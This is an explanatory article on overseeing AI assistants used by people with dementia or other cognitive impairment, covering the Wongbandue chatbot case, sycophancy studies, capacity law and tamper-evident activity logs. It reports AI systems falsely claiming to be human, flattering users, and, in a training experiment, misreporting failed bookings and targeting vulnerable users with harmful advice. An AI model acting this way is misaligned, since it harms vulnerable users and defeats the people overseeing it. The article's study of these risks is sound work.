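# Overseeing AI assistants whose users cannot judge what the assistant does

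## Why the user's approval is not enough

An AI assistant is a computer system that talks with a user and may also act for them by sending messages, buying things or changing settings. Some users cannot reliably judge how well an assistant serves them, because of dementia, a stroke or a learning disability. Makers of most consumer products depend on customers to notice faults, but for these users a relative, a nurse, a public authority or the company that supplies the assistant (the vendor) has to notice them instead. Care homes, home-care agencies, courts that appoint guardians and telecare services, which watch over people at home through alarms and sensors, have long had to protect people from human carers whom those people could not assess. AI mostly changes the scale of the problem, since one vendor may supply the same assistant to millions of homes.

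### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

On 25 March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, fell on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot he thought was a woman. He died three days later, aged 76. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, reconstructed the events from chat transcripts and interviews with the family.

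Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically but never regained the concentration to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Facebook was his main social life outside the family.

Meta had created the Billie persona and ran it on its Facebook Messenger app. Wongbandue's first message to it was just the letter "T", apparently a typing slip, and flirtatious replies followed. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chat had a notice at the top that the messages were generated by AI, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles appeared beside the persona's name, with "AI" in smaller type underneath.

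Retellings differ on the invitation. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* reports that the chatbot repeatedly invited Wongbandue to a specific address. In the transcript as Horwitz describes it, the chatbot offered to come to New Jersey, and Wongbandue suggested that he visit instead. The chatbot replied that "Billie" was a 20-minute drive away and could leave her door unlocked. He asked several times whether she was real, and the chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It gave the address and a door code only after that, when he asked where she lived. A safeguard that looked for street addresses would therefore have caught only the last step.

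His family knew about the confusion, and on the morning of 25 March they knew he was packing to see a friend in New York, where he no longer knew anybody. They did not know about the chatbot. Linda suspected robbers. She put their daughter on the phone to him, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who told Linda they could not stop him from leaving and persuaded him to carry an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device. He set off at 8.45 that evening and fell about half an hour later. (*Incident 1180* (2025), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives the same dates for the fall and the death.) The family did not open Messenger and find the chat until the next day. The whole conversation was about a thousand words, perhaps five minutes' reading, but until then nobody who would have understood it had seen it.

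A Meta employee who had checked Wongbandue's transcript against the company's own rules would probably have passed it. Horwitz obtained those rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages for the staff and contractors who train Meta's chatbots. They did not restrict a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet. They also did not require accuracy, and one example of permitted output was the claim that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. They allowed romantic conversation with children until Horwitz asked about it and Meta removed the passage. The provisions on false information and on romance with adults were still in force as of August 2025. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still proposing dates, including one to a Reuters reporter.

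### Four checks that start with the user

Companies usually learn about bad service when customers complain, correct the mistake on the spot, leave, or give a poor rating. Each of these requires someone to recognise that the service was bad.

To complain, a user also has to remember what happened and know whom to tell. Wongbandue had doubts, but he raised them with the chatbot.

An assistant that tends to give in to objections is most dangerous to a user whose objections are often mistaken. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a woman with dementia that she has already taken her evening tablet, and she objects. If the assistant gives in, she may take a second dose. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked 13 versions of openly available language models multiple-choice questions, then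 challenged correct answers with a bare objection such as "are you sure?" Every version trained to be an assistant dropped correct answers more often than the raw text predictor it came from. When the objection named a different answer, most of the trained models gave up answers they were confident in about as readily as answers they were unsure of. The models were small and the questions were exam-style, so the results don't show how often an assistant would give in about medication.

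Sycophancy, as researchers call this habit, means agreeing with or flattering the user when the situation calls for something else. It also weakens the other two checks. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. It also describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who got the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again, so such customers are probably less likely to leave. In another experiment, telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person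 made no significant difference to their judgements, which suggests that a small label under a profile picture may do little. The participants were American adults with an average age of 38. The study did not measure the effect on people with dementia, though there is no obvious reason to expect it to be smaller.

Users' ratings can miss harm that the users have not noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations in which the assistant risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution fantasy, got more approval than average. So did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where the user had acted on the assistant's script and, often, said they regretted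 it.

Economists have long studied two versions of this difficulty. The principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has their own interests and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. For example, a landlord living abroad may rely on a letting agent who collects the same fee whether or not they press the plumber to fix a leak. The landlord can still fly home and check the repair. With credence goods, inspection does not help, because the buyer cannot judge the quality of the service even afterwards. If a mechanic replaces a gearbox part and the car then runs, the driver never finds out whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

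Which services are credence goods depends on the buyer. Most people know by the evening whether the groceries they ordered have arrived, but someone who does not remember ordering them cannot tell. For that user, nearly everything an assistant does becomes a credence good. There is also a conflict of interest, since the user relies on the assistant while the vendor trains it and earns money from its use. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the company's chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on boosting engagement. Medicine has faced a similar imbalance for much longer, and it does not rely on patient satisfaction to address it. As Sharma and colleagues point out, doctors control patients' access to prescription drugs and shape how patients understand their own health, and medical institutions respond with ethical training and a duty to act in the patient's interest.

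### What happens when vendors train on approval

User approval is a weak check on assistants, but vendors cannot simply ignore it, because approval also shapes how assistants are trained. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and then usually adjust it using people's judgements of which replies are better, which makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Some vendors also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. Training cannot distinguish approval that users gave because the service was good from approval they gave because they could not see the failure.

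Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model down when it admitted the error. During training, the model came to report failed bookings as successful or to talk the user out of the trip.

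In a therapy-style setting, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement, such as to go back to drugs. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to pick them out and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the profiles did not describe the users as gullible.

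The attempted repairs worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, reduced the behaviour only a little. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model still steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to spot. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed, and in the 2% condition they did not change at all. The experiment had no real users, and by the paper's own account parts of the set-up were unrealistic, so it cannot establish how often any product behaves like this. But it shows that an average over all users can look good while a small group is being harmed, and the people in that group are the least likely to report it.

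A milder version of this soon happened in public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI later wrote that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, this weakened the main signal that had kept the model from being too agreeable, and ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the effect. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's manner, but OpenAI went ahead because its other test results were good.

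*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the usual explanation: if the people comparing replies favour those that match the user's premise, a model trained to predict their choices learns to score agreement highly, and training an assistant on those scores strengthens its tendency to agree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation by testing when sycophancy appeared in three small models whose makers had published every stage of training. After fine-tuning on example conversations, but before any preference training, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge, however, that human approval may have had an indirect influence, because much of the example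 data was written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined preference data and found only a modest bias towards agreeable replies, often when the user was right. So a vendor that promises never to train on users' clicks has removed one cause of sycophancy, but quite possibly not the main one.

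The same researchers found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This is the more important finding for users with dementia, because an assistant for them will almost certainly keep such a profile. Remembering names, routines and medicines is much of its value. Reviewers therefore need to look for two kinds of fault. A shared fault lies in the model or product and can affect every user, as the GPT-4o update did. A personal fault comes from one user's settings, stored memories or connected accounts, such as a saved note that a dead brother is coming to stay, and testing other people's assistants will not reveal it.

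### Which users, and which harms

Many competent adults cannot judge an assistant's answer about tax law or a biopsy result, but they can get a second opinion, find out later that the tax office disagrees, and complain. They also have this difficulty only with particular subjects. Children have it with far more, but parents have recognised authority over a child's devices, and the child grows out of the problem. Adults with a lasting impairment have neither protection. They may be unable to judge the assistant on any subject, and the difficulty may get worse. Yet nobody may overrule an adult simply for making a bad decision, as the police in effect told Linda Wongbandue. Rule-makers also pay these adults less attention. When Reuters began asking questions, Meta removed the passages about children and kept those about adults. Adults with a lasting impairment are the main reason for oversight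 by somebody else, although how much of it they need varies greatly with the severity of the impairment.

Nobody seems to know how many users cannot judge what their assistant does. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one in 300 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations they sampled from a week in December 2025. But their category mostly captures isolation and mental-health crises, so a person with mild dementia asking about the weather would not be counted.

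A reviewer acting for such a user has six harms to catch:

- Wrong advice, for instance about a dose, a bill or whether a symptom can wait.
- Manipulation, which includes romantic pressure and false claims to be human, and also the quieter steering that appeared in the booking experiment.
- Unwanted spending, from a duplicate grocery order to a subscription the user never understood.
- Disclosure of private facts, such as a diagnosis, a bank balance or the hours when the user is alone.
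- Neglect of an emergency, where the user describes a fall or chest pain and the assistant carries on chatting.
- Dependence. This one is awkward to define, because a person with memory loss may sensibly rely on an assistant for every meal and tablet. It becomes a harm when the assistant displaces the people in the user's life, or when an outage leaves the user unable to cope.

The research so far is mostly about wrong advice, manipulation and dependence. An assistant with a payment card, an address book or a microphone in the bedroom could also misspend money, disclose private information or miss an emergency. The closest evidence on these risks is again the booking experiment. A model that reports a failed booking as done might also tell the user it had called for help when the call had failed.

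Four kinds of reviewer could check the assistant. Family members know the user best, and one of them may also be the user's representative, a person with legal authority to decide for them, such as a guardian or the holder of a power of attorney. Clinicians and care workers see the user's health and daily routine. The vendor holds the data and can scan conversations automatically, but it also sells the product. Regulators and independent auditors are not involved in the sale. All of these reviewers have the same three tools, which are logs, remote monitoring and inspection. A log is a time-stamped record of what the assistant was told, what it said and what it did. Remote monitoring means observing a person, a home or an assistant from elsewhere, live or nearly so, with alerts when something looks wrong. Inspection is a periodic examination by an outside body against published standards,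 with power to demand changes. The AirTag in Wongbandue's jacket was remote monitoring, and it let his family follow him from the front door to the hospital, but nobody was monitoring the chatbot.

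## Establishing what the user can decide and who may act for them

When Wongbandue packed for New York, nobody had yet assessed which decisions he could still make for himself. Anyone setting up oversight has to start with that assessment. Without it, a reviewer may interfere, however kindly, with choices the user is able to make, or leave the user at risk by not steping in on choices they cannot make.

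### Capacity applies to one decision at a time

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Retaining the information briefly can be enough, so a woman who chose a film at noon and has forgotten which one by teatime may still have made a valid choice. The law presumes capacity, and an unwise decision does not prove its absence. Anyone who disputes a person's capacity must first take all practicable steps to help them decide, and then show that they more likely than not lack it.

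Judges therefore work out what a person needs to understand for each kind of decision. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, social media and the internet* summarises two linked cases from 2019 in which Mr Justice Cobb treated internet use as separate from decisions about care or contact with other people. He thought that combining them could take away a freedom that matters a great deal to disabled people. He admitted that this approach gives some odd results. For example, the woman in the second case could decide where to live but not what care to have there.

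Capacity can also come and go, and English judges have differed over people who face the same sort of decision every day. In a case about a woman with diabetes, Local Government Lawyer reports, Mr Justice Newton treated managing the disease as one "macro-decision" and held that she lacked capacity for it, even though she could sometimes make the small daily choices. Sir Mark Hedley took a similarly long view of money, and the Law Gazette quotes him describing the management of one's affairs as "an ongoing act". Mrs Justice Lieven later declined to prefer either the long view or orders that apply only when a person's capacity fails, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity*. In her view, the choice depended on how the particular person loses capacity. Landmark Chambers' *Fluctuating capacity* questions whether the long view fits the statute, which tests ability "at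 the material time".

An English court must prefer making a single decision itself to appointing a deputy (a person who decides on someone's behalf), and a deputy has no power over any matter that the person can decide. In the United States, by contrast, the limited evidence cited in *Supported Decision making* suggests that the vast majority of guardianships are still plenary, meaning that they cover everything. A vendor that ships a single "carer mode", which gives whoever has the password control over every setting, has in effect built a plenary guardianship into the product.

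### Helping someone decide, and deciding for them

In supported decision-making, a helper explains the options and the person chooses, whereas in substituted decision-making somebody else chooses for them. *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, 2021) describes countries around the world rewriting their laws to encourage supported decision-making and curtail guardianship. Although the United States, unlike most countries, has not ratified the United Nations disability convention, *State Supported Decision-Making Laws and Court Decisions* counts at least 40 states with legislation that refers to supported decision-making. An AI assistant could be a useful supporter because it can repeat an explanation as often as the person needs. But it also chooses the wording, so a reviewer has to check the support as well.

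Being someone's son or wife does not by itself give authority to decide for them. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person who still has capacity can grant a lasting power of attorney covering property, personal welfare or both. If they never granted one, the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy and require the deputy to submit reports. Anyone giving everyday care has legal protection if they take reasonable steps to check the person's capacity and reasonably believe they are acting in the person's best interests. Attorneys, deputies and carers must all consider the person's past and present wishes and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same end.

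That last duty leaves room for the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks, even when those risks are not small. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Tanis and Lewis have applied this idea to AI. A working group of people with dementia, writing for the charity federation Alzheimer Europe, asked for protection from people who would take advantage of them but added "don't wrap me in cotton wool either". People in the early stages have the strongest claim to be left alone, but the group pointed out that they can be more exposed to fraud than those further on, because they live more independently and may not notice the danger.

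### How protection feels to the people protected

Meng and colleagues studied 45 people aged 60 or over with a cognitive impairment: 22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe. They had used health or companionship products with conversational AI, such as medical question-and-answer assistants and memory trainers. The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly, and doctors or relatives spoke for the other 14. From the transcripts they identified five mechanisms through which the products shaped what people could do:

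- AI capability constraint. The product narrows or hedges its answers. A man who asked whether his dizziness was serious heard that there were many possible causes and that he should contact a doctor.
- Human oversight embedding. Another person has to read or approve something before the user acts on it. One product told a man to show its answer to his daughter.
- Cognitive engagement maintenance. The product prompts the user to think. It asked a man who had mislaid his medicine whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he slowly remembered.
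- Human–AI relationship regulation. The product cuts long chats short or steers the user towards other people. One man, who described himself as quite addicted to the internet, laughed that the robot pushed him away.
- Risk transparency and control. The product warns about recording or danger, and often a relative manages the settings. One woman did not fully understand a warning but stopped what she was doing anyway.

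In the sharpest example, a 60-year-old man with mild impairment wanted to change the time of a reminder and thought he could just press the button. He could not, because the app required family confirmation, which meant a second person had to show their face to the camera. He also complained about step-by-step questioning when he was tired, and said that this kind of care suffocated him.

Almost everyone with mild impairment and many with moderate impairment described such conflicts. They accepted some limits. The man with the dizziness trusted the product more because it would not diagnose him, but he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

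There were almost no complaints among people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues conclude that protective measures support these users but can restrict people with milder impairment. Users' own accounts support the conclusion about mild impairment. The evidence about severe impairment is much weaker, because all 11 of those people were among the 14 whom somebody else represented. A relative said of one woman that "she just does whatever she's told", which might mean that she was content, resigned or unable to object. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that such users spent less time with the products, expected less of them and had carers who clicked for them. The best first-hand support comes from a 69-year-old man with moderate impairment, who said that he would once have been angry, but that he could feel his brain declining and limited information now suited him.

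The proxies also saw the patients in different settings, doctors mostly in clinics and relatives at home. (The paper's text counts seven of each, but its tables list six doctors and eight relatives.) People with memory problems were recalling past use in a single interview, and the researchers had no logs to compare with their accounts. The researchers recruited through hospitals and community health centres, so the study leaves out people whom no service had noticed. Interviews also cannot establish whether any of the measures prevented harm. The face check annoyed a man who could probably have managed without it, but nobody knows how many dangerous changes it stopped elsewhere.

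### Sorting the assistant's tasks

It is therefore better to set restrictions task by task than by severity alone. For each task, the questions are whether this user would notice a mistake in time to correct it, and how much damage the mistake could do if they didn't.

In an invented case, Maureen is a 78-year-old retired school cook who has moderate Alzheimer's disease and lives alone. She is fairly sharp until mid-afternoon and often muddled by evening. Her son Colin holds a lasting power of attorney for her property and affairs.

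The choice of music is entirely hers. She knows within seconds whether she likes a song, and a bad one wastes three minutes. Nobody needs to approve the choice or read about it afterwards. This would still be true if her dementia became severe and she could only tap along or turn away.

A medication reminder involves several decisions. Maureen can tell that an eight o'clock alarm wakes her and that nine would suit her better, but she cannot tell whether a long delay is safe with her blood thinner, or reliably remember by evening whether she took the morning tablet. Her pharmacist could set a window, such as eight to ten, within which she moves the alarm as she likes, and the assistant could refer any change outside it to a person. The man who met the face check might not have objected to that. He does not say what his reminder was for, which matters because a reminder to water the tomatoes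 does not need a second person's approval.

*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) divides a search for health information into stages, from recognising a need to digesting the results, and sketches how much independence software might have at each. Maureen can describe an ache and follow the advice "ring the surgery this morning", but she cannot check the reasoning that connects them. The assistant can search and summarise for her. It should not encourage her to change a medicine without a clinician, and chest pain should lead straight to a call for help. One man told Meng and colleagues that he sometimes just wanted a general idea, so referring every question to a doctor, though simpler, would not always suit users. Somebody should read a sample of the answers later, because Maureen will not catch the wrong ones.

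Purchases are harder to judge one at a time. Maureen can see whether a new cardigan fits, but not that she has just bought her fourth bag of cat food in a fortnight. Hedley's view of money as a continuing activity makes sense here. A weekly budget and a check for duplicates would let Maureen do most of her shopping herself, while decisions about subscriptions and large sums could go to Colin. The limit could be lower after six in the evening, since software can switch rules by the clock much more easily than a court can. Meng and colleagues would go further and have the product adjust to signs of confusion, such as slow replies, but they leave the testing to future research. Their approach would also let the vendor's software decide when the vendor's own customer loses a say. A fixed evening limit is cruder, but Maureen can understand it and Colin can check it.

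Under the Mental Capacity Act, someone who lacks capacity to buy necessary goods must still pay a reasonable price for them, and whether goods are "necessary" depends on what the person needs at the time. Her first bag of cat food plainly qualifies. The fourth probably doesn't, but Colin may still not get a refund.

Before messaging a stranger, Maureen would need to understand what Cobb set out in the internet cases. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy, this includes understanding that people online may lie about who they are and may want to exploit her. Cobb left out the risk that internet use becomes compulsive or distressing, because many people with full capacity ignore it. So Colin cannot prove that she lacks capacity by pointing out that she is online all day. Somebody could ask her, earlier in the day and in plain words, how she would know that the man is who he claims to be.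 If she can weigh that up, she may write to him, even if doing so is unwise. If she cannot, the assistant should hold the message until a person has looked at it.

Blocking the man is a bigger step. The court itself has to make any order prohibiting a named person from contacting her, and it cannot give that power even to a deputy. A block list controlled by a relative can come uncomfortably close to imposing the same prohibition without a judge. It would also miss the danger Wongbandue met, where the stranger was the chatbot, so a rule about strangers has to cover personas the vendor supplies.

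### Choosing the arrangement in advance

Many of these rules would be fairer if Maureen had set them herself. In an advance choice, a user who can still make these decisions names the reviewers, limits what they may see and do, and sets dates for reassessment.

*Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place* (Berridge, 2024) presents evidence that people can do this. In a pilot, 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and their care partners worked through a planning tool called Let's Talk Tech, which covers location tracking, home sensors, cameras and AI companions. Afterwards, the partners' knowledge of what the other person wanted was 30.5% more accurate. Of the people with Alzheimer's, 25 wanted to be able to pause a technology for privacy, 26 wanted to stop using one that made them uncomfortable, and 21 wanted somebody to ask them again later in case their feelings had changed. The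 group was small, and everyone in it had mild disease and a partner willing to take part, so the pilot cannot show how well such choices match what people want years later. Berridge also describes earlier research in which every adult child underestimated how well their parent could understand monitoring technology, which is a good reason not to let Colin fill in the form alone.

Suppose Maureen made her choices at 76, when her dementia was mild. Colin would receive her weekly spending total and an alert when she wrote to somebody new. Her friend Pat, a retired nurse, would read a few of the health answers each month. Nobody would read the rest. Restrictions in the power of attorney itself bind Colin, whereas anyone deciding in her best interests must consider a separate written statement but may depart from it. They must also consult anyone she has named, including Pat, where that is practicable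 and appropriate.

A person's capacity to make a decision can change over time, so the arrangement needs regular reviews. Every six months is a reasonable guess, with an extra review after a hospital stay, a change of medicine or a major update to the assistant. Reviewers should be able to loosen the rules as well as tighten them, because someone recovering from a stroke may regain abilities, and someone confused by an infection may be back to normal within weeks.

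### When the user later objects

Maureen, who is 78, says Colin is spying on her. She unplugs the assistant when he visits and does not remember agreeing to anything.

Before anyone relies on her old signature, somebody has to find out, with simple explanations and at her best time of day, whether she can now decide who sees her spending and hears about her messages. If she can, her present decision prevails, even if Colin thinks it reckless. If she can also understand what the power of attorney does, she can revoke it.

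If Maureen cannot, she can no longer revoke the power, but her objection still counts. The Mental Capacity Act lists past and present wishes without ranking them. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (June 2026), the UK Supreme Court gave present feelings more weight in a related area. It held that people who lack legal capacity to decide on their living arrangements may still give or withhold valid consent to confinement, if they are aware enough of their situation to know and communicate whether they are happy with it. The case concerned confinement, not the monitoring of an assistant, so it helps Maureen only by analogy.

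The same ruling carries a risk for users who don't object, because others may now take their contentment for consent. That inference is shaky when a flattering assistant may have produced the contentment. Guidance from the Department of Health and Social Care (2026), *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, warns staff that compliance is not automatically consent. It tells them to watch for fear or pressure and to look at behaviour as well as words, so unplugging the assistant would count as an objection.

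The next step is to find out what Maureen minds. If she minds Colin receiving the alerts, Pat could receive them instead. If she minds anyone knowing whom she writes to, the assistant could be prevented from messaging strangers, which would leave nothing to report. The spending limit can probably stay, since it protects her without anybody reading her conversations. Most people in Berridge's pilot wanted to be able to stop when they became uncomfortable, and a reviewer should ignore Maureen's discomfort in favor of her earlier wishes only to prevent serious harm.

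If Maureen's complaints began in the week that a new online friend appeared, the friend may have told her to get rid of Colin. Colin should then keep the limit on payments while Pat, or someone else with no stake in the money, talks to Maureen alone. This should take only days. If they still cannot tell whether the objection is Maureen's or her friend's, the Court of Protection can decide.

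## Recording what the assistant does

Pat can ask Maureen whether her new friend told her to get rid of Colin, but Maureen may not remember. If the assistant carried the messages between Maureen and her friend and kept a log, Pat could look them up. The same goes for the cat food, the evening tablet and any other dispute about what happened while Maureen was alone with the assistant.

### What an entry should contain

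A useful entry records the time, what the user asked for, which sources and saved memories the assistant used, what it did, who authorised that, which model version and settings it was running, and what happened in the end. Here is an invented entry for the fourth bag of cat food.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Wednesday 14 October 2026, 15:12 |
| Request | Maureen, by voice: "Get some food for Biscuit" |
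| Sources and memory | Saved note of 1 October, "cat food has run out"; supermarket price list |
| Action | Ordered one 2 kg bag of dry cat food, £9.50 |
| Authorised by | Maureen, within the £60 weekly budget that Colin set on 3 August |
| Version and settings | Model 4.2, updated 9 October; duplicate check on, no result returned |
| Outcome | Supermarket confirmed the order at 15:13 and delivery on 15 October at 10:05 |

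Colin can work out most of the problem from this entry. The saved note went out of date when the first bag arrived, and nothing removed it. That is a personal fault, and he can fix it by deleting the note. The duplicate check was on but returned nothing, which may be a shared fault. Because the entry includes the version, the vendor can search for other homes where the check has failed since the 9 October update.

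The logged outcome has to come from the supermarket, because a log built from the assistant's own statements would have repeated the false booking reports in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. An assistant's explanation of why it acted has a similar weakness, since it is also output from the model under review. A list of the information the assistant had when it acted is more useful.

The record also needs to include failures, such as a blocked payment or a call for help that did not connect, and changes to the settings, whoever makes them. If Colin doubles the spending limit on Monday and a television arrives at his own house on Thursday, Pat should be able to find both events in the record.

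### Protecting the log from later changes

The vendor usually runs the computers that hold the log, and it may have the most to lose from an embarrassing entry. Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter or delete old ones. Anyone correcting a mistake adds a new entry that refers to the original. Administrators can sometimes get around this restriction, so the log should also be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change leaves a trace that other people can find.

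The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function (H) turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. The software takes the fingerprint of each entry (e) and combines it with the previous link in the chain (f) to make the next link:

fₙ = H(H(eₙ), fₙ₋₁)

Suppose somebody changes entry 200 from "call failed" to "call connected". The entry's fingerprint no longer matches link 200, and correcting that link breaks link 201, and so on to the end of the chain. The vendor could still recompute every link from 200 on, so somebody else has to hold a copy of a recent link. Pat's phone could save one every night. Each copy would be a few dozen characters long and reveal nothing about Maureen.

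A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or an event that never got an entry.

How long to keep records is more a matter of judgement. A slow fraud may take a year to be discovered, but the full text of Maureen's conversations is the most intimate record anyone holds of her life. One reasonable compromise is to keep conversations for six months to a year, and records of payments, permissions and settings for six years, the usual time limit for contract claims in England. The vendor should suspend deletion during a dispute. If it stores the text separately from the chain, it can delete old text but keep the fingerprints, so the remaining log can still be checked.

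### The proposal by Chan and colleagues

Airlines and stockbrokers have had to keep detailed records for decades. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human involvement. The idea of keeping similar records for them owes much to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

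An agent identifier is a label on what the assistant sends out, such as a supermarket order, so that the recipient knows an AI is involved and perhaps which one. The label can link to an "agent card" that names the vendor and lists the assistant's permissions and past incidents. A shop could refuse orders from unlabelled assistants, and a regulator could trace a scam to the company responsible. The card for Maureen's assistant would have to provide this information without revealing that she has dementia, which a fraudster could exploit.

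In real-time monitoring, software examines the assistant's actions as they happen and can pause them, without anyone having to store a record. But the software has to decide on the spot, so Chan and colleagues think it suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on disclosing private information. It would probably miss a user who, over four months, stopped talking to anyone except a companion assistant.

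Activity logs can capture slow changes like that. Chan and colleagues want them kept by vendors and by the shops, banks and other services that an assistant deals with. The vendor's log records the assistant's behaviour more fully, while a bank's log better shows the effect on the account. Some logs may have to outlast the assistant, and if a family changes products, a reviewer may need to join the old log to the new one.

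These measures are easiest to apply when a vendor runs the assistant on its own computers. But a grandson could instead install an open model on an old PC in the spare room. Chan and colleagues suggest two alternatives for such decentralised deployments. Companies that rent out computing power could require large customers to prove that they have adopted the measures, but this would miss a single home PC. Banks and shops could also require identifiers, which might cover the assistant on that PC unless it used their websites the way a person does.

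Requiring identifiers could push everybody towards a few approved vendors, some of them with invasive logging. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest exploring voluntary standards, with free tools modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that issues security certificates to websites. They also suggest that visibility into business uses may matter more than visibility into personal ones. That makes sense for most people, but for users like Maureen visibility into personal uses matters more, because she doesn't have the accountants and customers who may notice a fault in a business.

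The proposal is a menu of options, and Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption. They tested none of it.

### Who may read the log, and in what form

When an assistant helps someone throughout the day, its log becomes a record of that person's day. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or vendors could use such records for surveillance, and they propose giving each reader only the access they need. The level of detail can range from totals to records without names to records that identify the person. The amount can also vary. A reader might see all the records, only the results of approved searches, or only particular records after giving a compelling reason.

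This scheme fits well with the limits Maureen set at 76 on what Colin and Pat may see. An auditor looking for a shared fault could work from records without names, while the rest of the log stayed locked. If Pat had good reason to suspect the new friend, she could ask to open his messages from the week when Maureen turned against Colin. Somebody other than Pat or Colin would have to agree. Each opening should create its own log entry, so that nobody can browse Maureen's messages unnoticed.

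Maureen should be able to read her own log. British and EU data-protection law already lets her ask the vendor for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, though she would probably need help.

Few relatives will read raw entries for long. An assistant in constant use could produce more text in a morning than Wongbandue's whole conversation with the chatbot. Colin needs a summary such as "Nine purchases, £58.20, including two bags of cat food. One payment blocked. Duplicate check failed twice. No change to the spending limit." He should be able to open the entries behind each item. Ordinary software can count these things without a language model, which removes one source of error. Pat's health answers are harder to summarize, and if a model has to do it, it should not be the assistant that gave them.

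### Standards and products since 2025

Standards bodies have begun to write detailed requirements for logging. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated alongside the international version, lists events that should trigger a log entry. They include a user's request and its outcome, the transmission of user information, software errors, suspected attacks and human intervention. The draft also covers storage and access for outsiders. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and logging adds cost and can slow the system down.

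*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the international draft had reached its final stage and a European companion, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), had gone out for comment, but neither was finished. CEN gives June 2027 as the publication date for the international standard. The details matter because, once the EU has formally cited a standard, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

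Work on payments has moved faster. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a purchase carries a digitally signed "mandate" that records what the user authorised. The user can sign for a particular basket, or sign in advance for purchases that meet set conditions, such as a maximum price. A mandate would make the "authorised by" line in Maureen's log much harder to fake. But it would prove only that she, or somebody holding her phone, approved the basket, and she would approve a fifth bag of cat food that she didn't need.

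### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and does not require a field for who authorised a purchase.

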